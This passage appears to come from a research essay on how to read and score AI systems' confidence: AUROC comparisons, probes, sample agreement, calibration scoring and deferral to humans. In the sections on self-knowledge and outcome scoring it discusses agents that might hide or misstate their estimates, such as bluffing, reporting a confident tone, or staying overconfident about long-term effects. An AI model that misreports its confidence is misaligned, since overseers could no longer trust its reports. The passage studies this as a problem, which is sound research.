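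Yadav and colleagues' figures don't support their general claim that diffusion models lose more of their ranking ability when the text contains errors. The AUROC fell by 0.089 and 0.025 in the two diffusion models, and by 0.113 and 0.012 in the other two. On average, the diffusion models ended up lower because they had started lower, and two models of each type are too few to attribute that to the architecture.

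Other measures of confidence outperformed token probabilities on the questions with swapped letters. A probe on LLaDA's activations raised the AUROC from 0.575 to 0.665, and a similar probe on LLaMA 3 raised it from 0.628 to 0.721, so both designs contained information that their token probabilities did not capture. But the LLaDA probe helped on only five of eleven question sets, made the ranking worse on one, and needed refitting for each task. Comparing LLaDA's answer with ten further answers worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.842 and an ECE of 0.117.

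These results do not refute the theory about training objectives. The theory concerns the sampling confidence of base models that answer directly, but the diffusion models had been instruction-tuned, and the researchers read confidence from the tokens the models fixed. A fairer test would measure the sampling confidence of a base diffusion model that answers directly.

### What each reading of confidence requires

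The table sets out what a future system would need for each way of reading its confidence to work.

| Reading | What the system must provide | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | Probabilities for whole answers, which the operator can see | A design that has no such probabilities, or reward training that pushes them towards 0% and 100% |
| Agreement among samples | Answers that vary when the system is uncertain, at an affordable cost per answer | Reward training that makes the system repeat one answer, or tasks that it can attempt only once |
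| Probe | Activations that the operator can see, with information about correctness in a readable form | A closed system, a new internal format, or a subject without labelled cases |
| Stated confidence | A way to communicate, and a disposition to report faithfully | Training that rewards a confident tone, or a benefit that depends on the statement |
| Choice to ask | An option to stop and ask, and a tendency to use it when uncertain | Training that rewards only finished tasks |

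The last two readings depend least on the system's design and most on its training. They would be the easiest to apply to an unfamiliar system, but their success in current models would be weak evidence that they would work there. A probe depends less on training because it doesn't require the system to report anything, but researchers would have to build a new one for each design.

### Does acting well require self-knowledge?

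Arguably, any capable agent must track its own uncertainty, whatever its design. An agent that never knew when it was unsure would skip checks it needed and waste effort on checks it didn't.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing a task and can pay 0.2 for a check that guarantees success. Without the check, it has a 95% chance of success on half its tasks and a 45% chance on the other half, like System B. It earns 0.7 on average if it never checks and 0.8 if it always checks. If it checks only the harder half, it earns (0.95 + 0.8)/2 = 0.875 on average. Any agent that averages more than 0.8 must therefore treat the two halves differently, so something inside it must distinguish them.

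This shows that the agent has some self-knowledge, but not that it has a probability estimate. It only needs to tell which tasks fall below a threshold, here 80%, and its habits could do this without a separate estimate. If the cost of a check varied from task to task, so would the threshold, and the agent would need a finer estimate to keep choosing well. But if a check cost only 0.02, the agent would do best to check every time and would gain nothing from self-knowledge.

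Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of text prediction has the same limit. A base model that can predict its own answers uses that information to adjust its probabilities, without having to put it into words.

Current agents show that a system can be skilled at a task without being good at recognising what it doesn't know. In the test of asking for help, the leading models solved most tasks when they had all the information, but few when they had to notice what was missing. An agent trained mostly on complete instructions has had little need to recognise incomplete ones. The argument therefore applies only to the kinds of uncertainty that affected the agent's success in training.

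An agent can need accurate estimates to do a task well without having any reason to report them faithfully. To bluff well, a poker player has to know how weak her hand is and hide it from the other players. An agent working alone benefits from using its estimate whether or not anyone else learns it. Agents that work in teams might do better if they share accurate estimates, and training on team results could then reward them for doing so. But this accurate reporting would result from the shared reward, and it might not extend to a human whose approval they needed.

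### Scoring any system by its outcomes

If accurate reporting does not come with competence, developers could train it directly. The Brier score needs only a stated probability and an outcome, so they could use it with a transformer, a diffusion model or a system whose workings nobody understands. A system without language could report its confidence through a single extra output. This is a strong reason to think that accurate reporting could survive a change in how AI is built, but the method works only where enough outcomes arrive in time.

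If a system recommends a policy whose effects take ten years to appear, its developer will probably have replaced it before anyone can score the recommendation. Developers can score forecasts about the first few months instead, but a system could learn to be accurate about those and remain overconfident about later effects.

Rare outcomes provide too little evidence. If an agent puts the chance of a serious accident at 0.1% per task when it is really 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 tasks will pass without an accident, and it takes about 300 tasks to bring that down to 5%. The Brier score also hardly penalises the mistake. Understating the risk tenfold adds 0.009² = 0.000081 to an expected score of 0.0099, an increase of less than 1%. Log loss adds about 0.014 to an expected loss of 0.056, or 25%, so it is much better suited to rare disasters. However, log loss has no upper limit, so it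 cannot be used in the reward that Damani and colleagues designed for correctness and calibration together, which works only with bounded scores.

Deferring to a human can hide outcomes. If an agent reports a 45% chance of success and a human blocks the action because of it, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded. The developer then scores mainly the high reports, and the agent has little incentive to make its low ones accurate. The developer could fix this by letting a random sample of the doubtful actions go ahead, but only where failure would do little harm.

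When nobody can check the outcome, the score depends on a person's judgement and rewards the system for predicting that judgement. Developers would then have to train on questions they can check and rely on honest reporting to carry over to the others. In current language models, honest reporting carries over only partly between subjects and question formats, and a system with a new design would need its own tests.
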